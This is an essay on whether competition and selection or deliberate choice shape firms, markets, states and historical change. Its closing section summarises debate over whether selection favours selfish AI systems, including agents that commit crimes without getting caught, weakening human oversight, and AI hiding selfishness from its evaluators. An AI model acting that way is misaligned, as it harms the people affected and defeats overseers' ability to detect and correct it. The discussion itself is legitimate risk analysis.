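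In their fuller model, a trader with wrong beliefs and logarithmic utility never survives in the long run. But if she is a pessimist, she can keep depressing the share price for much of the market's life, long after her wealth has become negligible. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later showed that the market selection hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or traders' aversion to proportional losses stays within fixed bounds. They conclude that it doesn't hold much more broadly. So even in models where a trader's errors never change and nobody learns to hide them, competition reliably eliminates the less fit only under fairly specific conditions.

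### Factories that survive and firms that grow

It is harder to say what makes a firm fit. Economists usually measure a factory's productivity by dividing the value of its sales by the cost of its inputs, so the measure reflects both how much the factory makes and how much it can charge. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated the two. They used five censuses of American manufacturing between 1977 and 1997, and chose eleven products that vary little in quality, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. For these products, they could measure each factory's physical output and calculate the price it charged.

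Suppose two concrete plants each spend 100 dollars. The first makes 12 loads and sells them for 9 dollars each, for revenue of 108 dollars. The second makes 10 loads but is the nearest plant to a busy building site, so it sells them for 12 dollars each, for revenue of 120 dollars. If one closes, it will probably be the first, which is more efficient but less profitable.

Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found that physically inefficient plants were more likely to close, but that the strength of demand for a plant's output mattered more for its survival. New plants tended to charge less than established ones, so the usual revenue-based measure had understated their efficiency. These findings are evidence that competition eliminates less profitable plants, and efficiency only partly determines profitability. A firm with loyal customers or a good location can therefore survive while being somewhat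 inefficient, even when it makes the same product as its competitors.

Selection depends on growth as well as closure, since good practices have to spread through the growth of the firms that use them. Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues examined this in *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), using large samples of Italian and French manufacturing firms. Firms in the same industry differed greatly in productivity, and the differences lasted for years. More productive firms tended to be more profitable, but neither productivity nor profit explained much of the difference in how fast firms grew.

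Selection is much slower when productivity is only weakly linked to growth. If a firm that is 20% more productive than its neighbour grows two percentage points faster every year, it will be about 2.7 times as large after fifty years, starting from the same size. If it grows only 0.2 points faster, it will be about 10% larger. A productive firm may not grow because its owners do not want a larger firm or cannot borrow, or because a manager who runs one workshop very well may not be able to run three well. Winter had pointed out that selection works only if profit leads to growth, which it did only weakly in these samples.

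Doubts of this kind led the economist Tjalling Koopmans to argue that if economists believe in profit maximisation because selection penalises anything else, they should put selection into their models and see what it produces. Blume and Easley did this for firms in 2002 and concluded that he was right to worry about the gap between profit maximisation and what selection produces.

### Why the oldest firm may be a poor teacher

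The firms that last longest may not be the ones to copy, even when the worst performers reliably fail. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Half of new firms had a skill of 1 and the other half 0. Each firm drew its luck once and kept it, like a shop that opens where the city later builds a station. In every period, the worst-performing tenth closed and new firms replaced them.

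When luck followed a normal distribution, the proportion of skilled firms rose steadily. When it followed a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous strokes of luck are rare but not negligible, the proportion rose at first and then fell back to about half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

This is because very long survival required extreme performance. If luck followed a bell curve, a performance of 6 would be about 245 times as likely from a skilled firm as from an unskilled one. With the simulation's long-tailed luck, it is only 1.4 times as likely, and a performance of 100 is almost equally likely from either. A performance of 2 is better evidence of skill, since it is 2.5 times as likely from a skilled firm. Someone choosing a firm to copy should therefore prefer one with good results to one with extreme results.

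The problem disappeared if firms drew new luck in every period, because a firm then had to survive many separate draws. It returned when luck accumulated over time and enough firms closed in each period. Denrell and colleagues did not simulate copying, but their result implies that an industry that copies its oldest firms may spread habits that had nothing to do with their survival. How often this happens depends on how long luck lasts in real industries, which a simulation can't establish.

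### Employers who pay for their prejudices

The same pressure that removes generosity should also remove costly malice. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Becker described an employer who dislikes hiring some group of workers and behaves as if their wage, w, were w(1 + d), where d measures the strength of his prejudice. Suppose men earn 20 dollars an hour and equally productive women earn 18. An employer with d = 0.2 treats the women as if they cost 21.60, so he hires only men and pays 2 dollars an hour more than he needs to. An unprejudiced rival hires the women and undercuts him. In Becker's theory, an employer who faces little competition can keep paying the extra wages out of his profits, but in a competitive industry he tends to lose his business to unprejudiced employers.

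Sandra Black and Philip Strahan tested a version of this in *The Division of Spoils* (2001). Until the mid-1970s, American regulations limited banks' ability to enter new markets. States lifted these limits at different times over the next 25 years. After deregulation, men's wages in banking fell by about 12% and women's by about 3%, while women's share of managerial jobs rose. Banks had apparently been sharing their protected profits mainly with men, and had less to share once rivals could enter. The staggered timing makes it easier to separate the effect of competition from nationwide changes in attitudes. But the wage data don't show whether banks changed their behaviour or lost ground to others, and they don't prove that managers had acted out of prejudice.

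In *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014), Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner followed firms using Austrian records that link workers to their employers. They treated an unusually low share of women, relative to the industry average, as a sign of prejudice in a new firm. Firms with some of the lowest shares closed about 18 months earlier than firms with a typical share. Those that survived hired more women over time. Elimination and changes in behaviour therefore both contributed, although managers may have been responding to pressure they foresaw or copying successful firms. The measure of prejudice is indirect, since a badly managed firm might both hire few women and fail early.

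An earlier death does not remove a practice if new founders keep bringing it back. Suppose unprejudiced firms last eight years on average and prejudiced ones six and a half, and one in five new firms has a prejudiced founder. If firms are equally large and none of them changes its policy, the share of prejudiced firms settles at

(0.2 × 6.5) / (0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 8) = 17%

A disadvantage of 18 months has reduced the share only from 20% to 17%, and the share will fall no further however long the competition lasts. To remove the prejudice, competition would also have to change who founds firms, for example by leaving the children of failed employers with less money to start their own. The same applies to values people would be sorry to lose. Owners who care about their workers may fail slightly more often and still make up nearly the same share of owners a century later, as long as new ones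 keep arriving.

Becker's argument also fails when it is customers who discriminate. If diners will pay more to be served by male waiters, a restaurant that hires only men earns more, and competition preserves the practice.

Andrei Shleifer argued in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) that people often blame greed for conduct that competition explains better. His examples were child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated company earnings and the commercial activities of universities. If one importer bribes customs officers to charge him a lower duty, he can undercut the honest importers, who must then pay bribes too or lose their customers, even if none of them is greedier than before.

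Shleifer and Becker describe the same mechanism, in which competition removes costly scruples as readily as costly prejudices. Shleifer's article relies on examples and reasoning rather than data like Black and Strahan's wage records, so it can't show how often scruples disappear. He was fairly optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and he expected richer people to be willing to give up more for the sake of ethical conduct. That greater willingness matters only where competition leaves people room to act on it, or where they can pass laws that bind their competitors too.

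### Laboratory rivals who change without being eliminated

In a laboratory, researchers can vary competition while holding everything else fixed. Gode and Sunder's random computer traders reached prices close to those of human traders and captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did. Random traders without a budget constraint did considerably worse. No trader went bankrupt, foresaw a threat or copied another, so the experiment tests none of the three routes. But it does show that a market can be efficient without selection or skill.

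Alvin Roth and colleagues tested how people respond to rivals in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991). In one game, a proposer offered to divide a sum of money with another player, who could accept or leave them both with nothing. The most common offers gave the other player 40% to 50%. In another game, several buyers, usually nine, bid for a single item, and the seller could accept or refuse the highest bid. The winning buyer kept the difference between his bid and the item's value. Within ten rounds, buyers in all four cities were offering the seller almost the full value of the item.

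The buyers probably still cared about fairness as much as before. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt showed in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) that even people who strongly dislike unequal outcomes may bid this way. A buyer has very little power over the division, because if he offers half, he will lose to somebody who offers more, and the seller will still end up with nearly everything. The buyers here conformed quickly and almost completely, without having to change what they valued.

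Competition can also make people search less before they choose. In *Rivals in the dark*, Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues invented a game in which two players draw samples from two uncertain options before choosing between them. The first to stop takes the option they prefer, and the other gets what is left. Phillips (2014), in *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, compares this to looking for a flat in a new city, where somebody else may take the good ones while you search carefully. People playing alone drew a median of 18 samples, and people with a rival drew one. Those who stopped first still got the better option 58% of the time.

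One sample may have been enough because the options were easy to judge. Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, therefore added harder cases to the game and tested 277 people. In the easy version, almost any sample was a fair guide. In the harder ones, rare extreme results made the option that usually looked better much worse on average than the alternative, so a short search was likely to mislead. People searching alone drew about 14 samples on average and people with a rival drew about 4, and neither group adjusted much to the difficulty. The shorter searches led to worse choices overall.

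Frey points out that a short search may still be efficient for someone whose rival could take the prize. It is less clear that the players lose as a group. When two players divide two options, one gets the better and one the worse however long they search, so haste mostly changes who gets which. Haste would do more harm when people look for flats, because their needs differ and they could all end up in homes that suit somebody else.

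Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig, in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, simulated the evolution of 1,024 agents that chose between urns with different average payoffs. Agents that earned more left more copies, with occasional mutations in how they searched. When agents competed only by leaving more copies, they evolved to search carefully and earned 3.12 on average, close to the maximum of 3.33. When two agents competed directly for a third urn, they searched less and earned 3.01 out of a possible 3.125. When each agent could take its opponent's urn and leave its own behind, they evolved to draw a single sample and earned 2.49, about what they would have earned by choosing at random.

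The last figure exaggerates the damage. Two agents that can only exchange urns always receive the same two urns between them, so their average is about 2.5 whatever they do. Their abilities are better evidence of the damage. These agents never evolved the habit of searching longer when the samples varied more, and they chose no better than the random strategies that Hintze and colleagues matched them against. The human players had reached nearly the same minimal search within one session by anticipating what a rival might do, whereas elimination took thousands of rounds to produce it in the simulated agents.

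### An experiment that replaced the worst performers

*Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues, 2026) combined elimination with human players. In every round, four players each received 100 points and could invest any part of them in a contest for another 100 points, which they shared in proportion to their investments. After each round there was a 10% chance that a newcomer would replace one of the players. In 12 sessions the newcomer replaced the player who had earned least in that round, and in the other 12 a player chosen at random. The 336 participants, 14 per session, earned more money the longer they stayed in.

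If all four players maximise their own profit, each invests 18.75 points and finishes the round with 106.25. If one of them invests 25 instead, she finishes with 105.8 and the others with 104.3. She gives up about half a point to reduce each opponent's total by about two, and one of them will now have to leave. This is the spiteful behaviour that Schaffer thought selection might favour. If all four invest 25, each finishes with 100. A player who invests 25 never earns less than the average of her opponents, whatever they do.

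Selection should therefore have raised investment, but Duffy and colleagues found that it lowered it, because people without selection invested even more than the spiteful amount. Over the whole experiment, investment averaged 25.4 under selection and 27.5 without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. From the fourth replacement cycle onwards, when most of the original players could be expected to have left, the averages were 25.0 and 27.7, a statistically significant difference. Investments also varied much less under selection, with a standard deviation of about 11 points instead of 19. Players finished with an average of 99.9 points a round under selection and 96.6 without it.

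The result supports both sides of the old dispute about survival and profit. Removing the worst performers reduced waste, as Friedman would have expected. But it moved investment towards 25, the level best for survival, although everyone would have earned more at 18.75.

It is less clear which route produced the change. Duffy and colleagues at one point credit the players with adapting to the threat of removal, but later they report a more direct test. They used newcomers' early decisions to estimate each one's chance of lasting under selection, then applied the same estimate to newcomers in the sessions where players were removed at random. The estimated chances were almost identical in the two groups, so the threat had apparently not changed how people began. Those who happened to start near 25 stayed, and the others left. Players who survived at least two replacements had started about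 9 points from 25 on average, compared with about 18.5 for the rest.

Elimination therefore seems to account for most of the movement towards 25. However, the test covers only each player's first cycle, and the long-lasting players moved slightly closer to 25 during that cycle, so some of them were probably adapting as well. Copying was difficult because players saw their opponents' average investment but not which choice had earned the most. In earlier experiments without replacement, which Duffy and colleagues cite, learning and imitation had pushed people towards the same spiteful level.

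Conditions in the experiment were unusually favorable to selection. The players knew exactly what would get them removed, could avoid it by following a simple rule, and could be removed after one bad round. A firm with savings can survive many bad years, and its managers may never learn which decision caused them.

### Measuring the speed of selection

Conformity changed behaviour fastest in these studies, taking a few rounds when people could see that a rival would take the prize. Elimination took hours in a laboratory that removed a quarter of the players at a time. Among real firms it is slower and much less complete, since large differences in productivity last for years and firms that discriminate keep appearing. Long-run predictions that competition will remove what people value usually rely on small disadvantages adding up over a very long time. None of the studies has followed a population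 long enough to see whether they do.

Researchers could learn more from existing kinds of data by separating the routes. Let s be a firm's share of its industry's jobs, and let z be 1 if the firm follows some practice and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the practice's share = Σ (old s × change in z) + Σ (change in s × new z)

The first sum covers firms that changed their practice, and the second covers firms that grew, shrank, closed or entered. A firm that closes keeps its last practice in this calculation. Suppose 40 of 100 equal-sized firms refuse to hire women. Ten years later, 10 of the 40 have closed and lost their share to firms that do hire women, and 15 have changed their policy. The practice has fallen from 40% to 15%, with 15 points due to policy changes and 10 to elimination.

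Telling conformity from copying would require evidence about what managers knew. A manager who anticipates competition should change her policy when she learns that rivals are coming, whereas one who copies should wait until a rival has visibly succeeded. The banking deregulation that Black and Strahan studied would suit this test, because banks could see new rivals coming and states deregulated at different times.

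The most useful records would follow firms for several decades and include their owners' aims as well as their profits. They would also need to cover people who start new firms after old ones fail, since a value that costs its holders money can persist indefinitely if enough newcomers share it.

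## Did competition or choice decide the large changes in history?

Company records cover a few decades at most, and a laboratory session lasts a few hours. History covers much longer periods, but nobody can rerun it with different decisions. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and eventually replaced hunting and gathering almost everywhere. It is the leading candidate for a large change that competition caused and few people wanted.

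### Why farmers replaced foragers

Assadi uses farming as his main historical example. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so it supports more people. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 500 farmers, and a fifth of either group can fight. If both groups want the valley, 100 farmers face 10 foragers, and it makes no difference which group has the better life. Jared Diamond, who popularised this account, called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't a mistake, because Stone Age people could not decide for humanity as a whole.

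Skeletons suggest that many early farmers lived worse than foragers. In many regions they were shorter and sicker than the people they replaced. The economist Samuel Bowles pointed out in New Scientist (2011) that crowding and living close to animals could have made farmers ill even if farming was an efficient way to get food. Damaged bones are also an unreliable sign of poor health. In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and his colleagues observed that a child who dies within days of an infection leaves unmarked bones, while one who survives a long illness may carry its marks for life. A cemetery with more damaged bones might therefore belong to the healthier village. Height depends partly on ancestry too, so where the farmers were immigrants, ancestry may explain why they were shorter.

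Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested whether farming took less work than foraging by estimating how many calories each returned per hour of labour. He used records of recent foragers and of farmers with hand tools. He counted the hours spent husking and grinding, which sometimes took half or more of a farmer's working time, and allowed for seed and for the roughly 10% of a cereal crop that spoils in storage. Farming returned about 1,040 calories an hour and foraging about 1,660. He then reduced the farmers' figure by 8%, because a family that relies on two crops runs a greater risk of hunger, and the foragers' by only 2%, because they eat many species. After a small further allowance for the wait between sowing and eating, farmers got 58% as much per hour as foragers.

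Most of the likely errors in these figures make farming look better. Recent farmers have metal tools and much better seed than the first farmers had, while recent foragers live mostly on poor land that farmers didn't want. But the foraging figures come from few groups and vary widely. A comparison of the two averages falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, though a test based on rankings passes it easily. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that farming spread because it was obviously easier, but not to establish the exact size of the gap.

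Somebody still had to plant the first fields. Suppose a forager's best hours bring in 2,000 calories each and her last hour of the day brings in only 600. An hour of planting that eventually yields 1,000 calories is better than that last hour but worse than her average. She therefore gains by farming a little. But as she plants more, she has to give up better and better hours of foraging, so by the same reasoning she should not farm full time.

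Bowles therefore explains the rest of the change by competition between groups. In a few places with unusual soil or scarce game, people came to depend on crops. Settled mothers did not have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they could raise more of them. Stored grain and livestock attracted raiders, so farmers had reason to arm themselves. They could then use their weapons and numbers to take their neighbours' land. In his later explanation, reported in WGBH's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013), property matters more, because a family has little reason to sow unless its neighbours accept that the harvest belongs to the family.

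Ancient DNA helps show whether farming spread because farmers migrated or because others copied them. The first farmers in most of Europe descended mainly from people who had come from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, so farming spread across most of Europe largely because farmers moved and multiplied. But in the Near East, where this kind of farming began, early farming peoples differed genetically from one another and descended largely from local foragers, so the practice must have passed between groups. Some foragers around the Baltic also took up parts of the farmers' way of life without mixing much with them. DNA can't show whether European foragers died in battle, caught the newcomers' diseases or were outnumbered.

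People in China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea began growing crops independently of the Near East, so a different decision in one village would hardly have kept the world foraging. For a long time, though, many people had room to choose. Rice took up to 5,000 years to domesticate in China, and many peoples combined a little cultivation with foraging for very long periods. Assadi admits in his Hear This Idea interview that no early farmer left a written account of preferring to hunt. The farming case is strong evidence that selection can decide a large historical change over thousands of years, but weaker evidence that people at the time disliked the result.

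### War as a selector of states

Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that because states have no government above them to provide security, those that defend themselves badly lose territory, influence or even their independence. States also copy whatever makes the strongest of them strong, and come under pressure to behave as the others do, which Waltz called socialization. For example, many armies imitated Prussia's general staff after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France a few years later. Waltz compared states to firms in a market, but he accepted that states disappear much less often, so imitation has to explain more of why states become alike.

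The sociologist Charles Tilly described how war could have produced the modern European state without anybody intending it. A king who wanted to fight needed money. Raising taxes required collectors and records of who owned what, and borrowing from merchants required courts that enforced debts. Kings who didn't build these things tended to lose to those who did. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He also found that rulers could pay for war in different ways. Russian tsars relied on coercing peasants, while Dutch cities borrowed from their merchants, and both methods worked for a long time.

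There is only one international system, so researchers can't compare it with others. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, compare it with itself at different times. Established industries usually resist new technology and lobby governments to block it. Milner and Solstad argue that a government has more reason to overrule them when power is spread among many states, because falling behind is then more dangerous. They measure how concentrated power is with

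concentration = √[(Σ πᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where n is the number of states and πᵢ is state i's share of the world's power resources, such as population, soldiers, steel and energy. Four equal states have a concentration of 0. If one of the four has 70% of the resources and the others 10% each, it is 0.6.

Milner and Solstad followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. Use of a technology per person grew by about 4.3% a year when the concentration of power among states was average, and by about 5.6% when it was one standard deviation lower. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but adoption did not help predict concentration. The study has more than 80,000 observations, but they all come from the same 188 years of one international system, and anything else that changed along with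 the balance of power could have contributed.

The leaders in this account mostly acted in anticipation of defeat rather than after it. Milner and Solstad quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

In 2015 Dafoe generalized from this kind of pressure, arguing that over longer periods and larger areas, military and economic competition gives technology a direction, because societies that turn down a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it. Historians who study one invention closely still usually find inventors, customers and officials making real choices about it. Japan's rulers chose to restrict guns and most foreign contact from the 1600s, and two centuries of peace on islands let them do so. That choice lasted only while nobody with better weapons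 was near. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army and navy within a few decades.

*Rise of the war machines*, which traces military technology over almost 10,000 years, fits this picture. It reports that improvements in weapons are predicted by the size of the world's population, the connections between regions, and earlier advances such as ironworking and horse riding, but not by the size or government of individual states. A ruler could apparently do little to change the overall pace, although this doesn't show how many rulers would have slowed it if they could.

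### Two ways to produce the same map of empires

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) tested whether war could explain where large states arose. They simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE as a grid in which every farming area began as a small independent community. Communities could gain or lose "ultrasocial" traits, which are institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. These traits were a burden to maintain, but states with more of them won more wars and held together longer, and winners could impose their traits on those they conquered. Military techniques spread from the steppe, the grasslands where horse-riding nomads lived, so war was fiercest near the steppe.

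The simulation accounted for up to 65% of the variation in how often large states had occupied each region. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe...*, later supported the same explanation with a statistical analysis of historical and geographical data.

A good fit doesn't show that institutions spread because they won wars. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) objects that the 2013 simulation started pressure from the whole steppe in 1500 BCE, centuries too early, and produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that don't appear in the historical record. The simulation also failed to reproduce the sudden growth of empires such as Persia and Rome after 600 BCE.

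In Bennett's own model, all states are equally well run. Each one conquers land until its supply lines are too long or its neighbours too strong. But its warrior class keeps growing, and once there is too little left to share, the warriors split into factions and fight a civil war. Each faction can then use its own base to reach land that was too far from the old capital, so collapse spreads states across the map. An earlier version of this model accounted for 60% of the same variation, almost as much as Turchin and colleagues had managed with selection among institutions.

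In both rival models, the pattern of empires arises without anyone planning it, but the models differ on whether better institutions won. Neither can be used to test how much rulers' decisions mattered, because the rulers in them have no aim except expansion, and the unexplained third or so of the variation could come from decisions, climate or bad data. Bennett also has to specify where and when people invented cavalry and improved farming, and the empires in his model change when he alters those dates.

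*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have become larger and more complex more often than they have become smaller and simpler. It treats this as a sign of a steady force toward size and complexity, but also describes many societies that shrank because they failed to develop institutions to control a larger area. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity reviewed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* draw on one databank, Seshat, so any errors in it could affect most of them.

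### States that no longer die

If war selects states, losing states should disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) follows states from 1816 onwards. About half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, and most of those died violently. But survival depended heavily on location. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take them first. In an earlier case, Poland's neighbours divided it among themselves in the late 1700s. A state cannot copy a neighbour's safer location, so some of this selection was for luck, as in the simulated industry where the oldest firms were no more skilled than the rest.

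After 1945, the conquest of whole states became rare. Countries still broke up, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did, and some merged, as the two Germanies did. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within months. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest that the United States promoted and enforced. Nuclear weapons and trade may also have made conquest less attractive, and these causes are hard to separate because they all appeared in the same few decades.

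The norm against conquest is one of the better examples of people changing what it takes to survive. A small country with a weak army can now last for generations, which would have been much harder in the Europe Tilly described. Countries still compete by copying each other, and they still fear falling behind, but they are almost never eliminated. However, the norm may depend on American power to enforce it, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 directly challenged it. If conquest becomes common again as American power declines, the decades in which it was rare will look like an effect of American dominance. Those decades will be much stronger evidence for choice if other countries keep resisting conquest without American leadership.

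### The abolition of slavery

Slavery existed in many societies for thousands of years and made slave owners rich, but now no country permits it by law. Britain did much to bring this about. Parliament banned British slave trading in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free enslaved people in most of the empire, paying their owners 20 million pounds, about 40% of the government's annual spending.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once its Caribbean plantations had become less important to an industrial economy. On that view, abolition was mostly another result of economic competition. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 with trade figures indicating that the plantations were still thriving when Parliament acted. If he is right, Britain accepted an economic loss for moral and political reasons.

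That still leaves open whether slavery would have ended anyway. MacAskill, relying on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, thinks it might not have. The British campaign grew out of a small network of Quakers and other activists, at a time when the American Revolution had made Britons unusually anxious about their moral reputation. Abolition could also fail, as it did in France, which ended slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802, and ended it again only in 1848. But enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolution, and several northern American states began abolishing slavery before Britain did. With so many separate attempts, one might eventually have succeeded even without the Quakers. The evidence that people's decisions changed the date of abolition is much stronger than the evidence that abolition would never have happened without them.

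The sugar trade resembles the earlier case of a legislature that raises farm wages and then has to keep out cheaper grain. In 1846 Parliament began to phase out the tariffs that favoured sugar from British colonies. Britain had already ended slavery in those colonies, so planters there had to pay wages while competing with slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, and many Jamaican estates failed. British shoppers who bought the cheaper sugar were paying for slavery abroad.

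Britain could limit this only by acting against its competitors. Its navy patrolled the African coast for decades, and in 1850 it seized slave ships in Brazil's own waters, after which Brazil closed its slave trade. Few other countries had the spare resources or the ships for such a campaign. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union later put millions of people to forced labour, so industrialization had not made coercion useless to governments that wanted it. Abolition is good evidence that a rich and dominant country can override competition for a long time, but weaker evidence that countries struggling to survive can do the same.

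### Constitutions, religions and reactors

Assadi accepts that some decisions have shaped events for centuries, and gives constitutions and religions as examples. John Adams predicted in 1787 that America's institutions would last for thousands of years, and that if they began badly, they would return to the right path only by accident. Wyoming still has as many senators as California because of a bargain delegates struck that year. Religious laws can last much longer, as with the bans on pork that many Jews and Muslims still follow.

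Such choices, like a rule about senators or pork, may last even amid fierce competition if they make little or no difference to a group's growth. Other features of a religion, such as encouraging large families, may last because they help it spread. Most written constitutions have not lasted nearly as long as the American one, so we can infer little from its survival about the chances that one drafted today will last.

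Restrictions on nuclear power are a better test, because they seem to have an economic cost. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and that the resulting pollution adds to medical bills and lost working hours. He grants that readers may dispute the example. Even if he is right about the cost, present-day evidence can't show whether a country can bear it indefinitely. If the restrictions reduced a country's growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, its economy would be only about 2.5% smaller after fifty years than it would have been without them, but 39% smaller after a thousand.

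### Whether fast change protects choice

Assadi thinks that modern people have this freedom partly because technology changes too quickly for selection to finish. He mentions the complaint that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if the next war is very different. In that case, the armies best suited to the last war don't have time to take over.

The growth formula for competing types shows how much time they would need. For the faster-growing type to go from 1% of the total to 99%,

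time = 2 ln(99) / (gA − gB) ≈ 9.2 / (gA − gB)

where gA − gB is its lead in growth per year. With a lead of one percentage point, it needs about 920 years. If a new technology changes what wins after fifty years, the type has gone only from 1% to about 1.6%. Farming had thousands of years to spread under fairly steady conditions, while no set of industrial institutions has had more than about 250.

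This protection would end if technological change slowed down. Assadi finds one argument for an eventual slowdown especially persuasive, and associates it with the engineer Eric Drexler. Because the laws of nature are fixed, most kinds of task probably have a best method, and improvements must shrink as people approach it. The wealth of the dream time may also end, if population growth overtakes economic growth. Assadi is less sure of this, and recommends a paper disputing the claim that population growth must eventually speed up again.

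The argument from fast change applies much better to some practices than to others. If copying gives a practice a lead of 20 points a year, it can go from 1% to 99% in about 46 years, within one technological era. Railways and telephones spread at roughly this speed. Religions and constitutions rarely do, because people don't abandon them as soon as a neighbour does better. Competition may also produce rapid change, as Milner and Solstad's results suggest, so a government might be free to choose its constitution but have very little freedom to refuse new technology.

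A slowdown would not necessarily bring all institutions under selection either. Large farming states went through thousands of years of slow technological change and frequent war. Nearly all became monarchies funded by taxes on peasants, but they still differed greatly in religion, law and family life. Selection seems to have determined how they raised armies and left much else undetermined, perhaps because the rest made little difference to who won wars.

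### What better historical evidence would look like

Historians could test Assadi's explanation by comparing periods. If he is right, neighbouring states should become more alike in the institutions that affect war and wealth when technology stays the same for centuries, and less alike when it changes quickly. If states stayed just as varied through long periods of slow change and intense competition, selection would be weaker than he supposes, and modern freedom would need less protection from it.

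Costly choices by poor or threatened societies would be especially informative, because Britain's campaign against slavery and Germany's closure of its reactors both came from countries with plenty to spare. If a weak state kept an expensive practice for several centuries, with strong rivals next door and no sea or patron to protect it, that would be strong evidence against the view that competition decides. So would a case in which the rivals eventually adopted the practice out of admiration. Evidence that such practices nearly always disappeared after a conquest, or were dropped just before one, would support that view.

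Either test needs a list of the attempts that failed. Historians know far more about the choices of the winners, because conquerors burn archives and peoples who die out leave few records of what they were trying to do. To avoid judging the power of choice by the few cases everyone remembers, historians could start with every state or sect that adopted some burdensome rule and follow all of them to the end, though this would be laborious.

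## How much room for choice do competing AI developers and AI systems have?

AI developers publish their policies and explain many of their decisions, so their intentions are easier to study than those of early farmers, which historians have to infer from bones and DNA. A few companies compete to build the most capable systems, and in 2026 the heads of two of them called for the whole industry to slow down. Competition may leave the companies little room to slow down. It may also affect AI systems directly, by spreading those best at gaining influence, regardless of what their designers wanted.

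### The argument that selection favours selfish AI systems

Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concluded that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" to describe traits that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, with or without malice.

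Hendrycks imagines a responsible company that tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor that tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and it can also commit crimes that go undetected. If such a crime would raise the day's profit by half on one day in a hundred, the competitor's agent earns 0.5% more on average. Its owner can grow faster, and other companies may copy the agent without asking why it does so well.

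He also expects supervision to weaken. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without finding a mistake they stop, because checking costs money. Later, AI systems design their own successors, and many generations pass in a short time. Hendrycks thinks careful developers can't prevent this alone, because others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs. He presents the story as speculative and proposes remedies, including constraints on what AI agents can do and institutions that encourage them to cooperate.

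### Whether AI systems are more like dogs or wolves

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets the three minimal conditions for selection: AI systems vary, some do better than others, and new versions inherit features from old ones. But they argue that selection tends to produce selfish creatures when it is *blind*, meaning that nobody chooses the traits. Dogs evolved under the same three conditions, and many breeds became meek because people killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding.

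Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich wrote that, by this test, AI systems are "still very much in a state of domestication". GPT-5 did not emerge from competition in the wild among varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself. AI development meets the minimal conditions but lacks blind selection and reproductive autonomy. Developers also borrow freely from one another and redesign large parts of a system at once, whereas natural selection works mostly on small changes that offspring inherit from their parents.

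A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. In a blog post about *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that even hostile governments have no use for AI systems that might turn on their makers. That gives governments a reason to avoid selfish systems, but they could still build one by mistake.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But customers can only reject a product for faults they know about, and while plane crashes are widely reported, a customer may never learn that an AI system lied to her.

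An AI system might exploit this by working out how people choose between systems and hiding its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would have to be selfish already to want to hide it, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. They add that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. However, traces of selfishness might first arise by accident in training, and the designers' checks could then favour the versions that hide it best.

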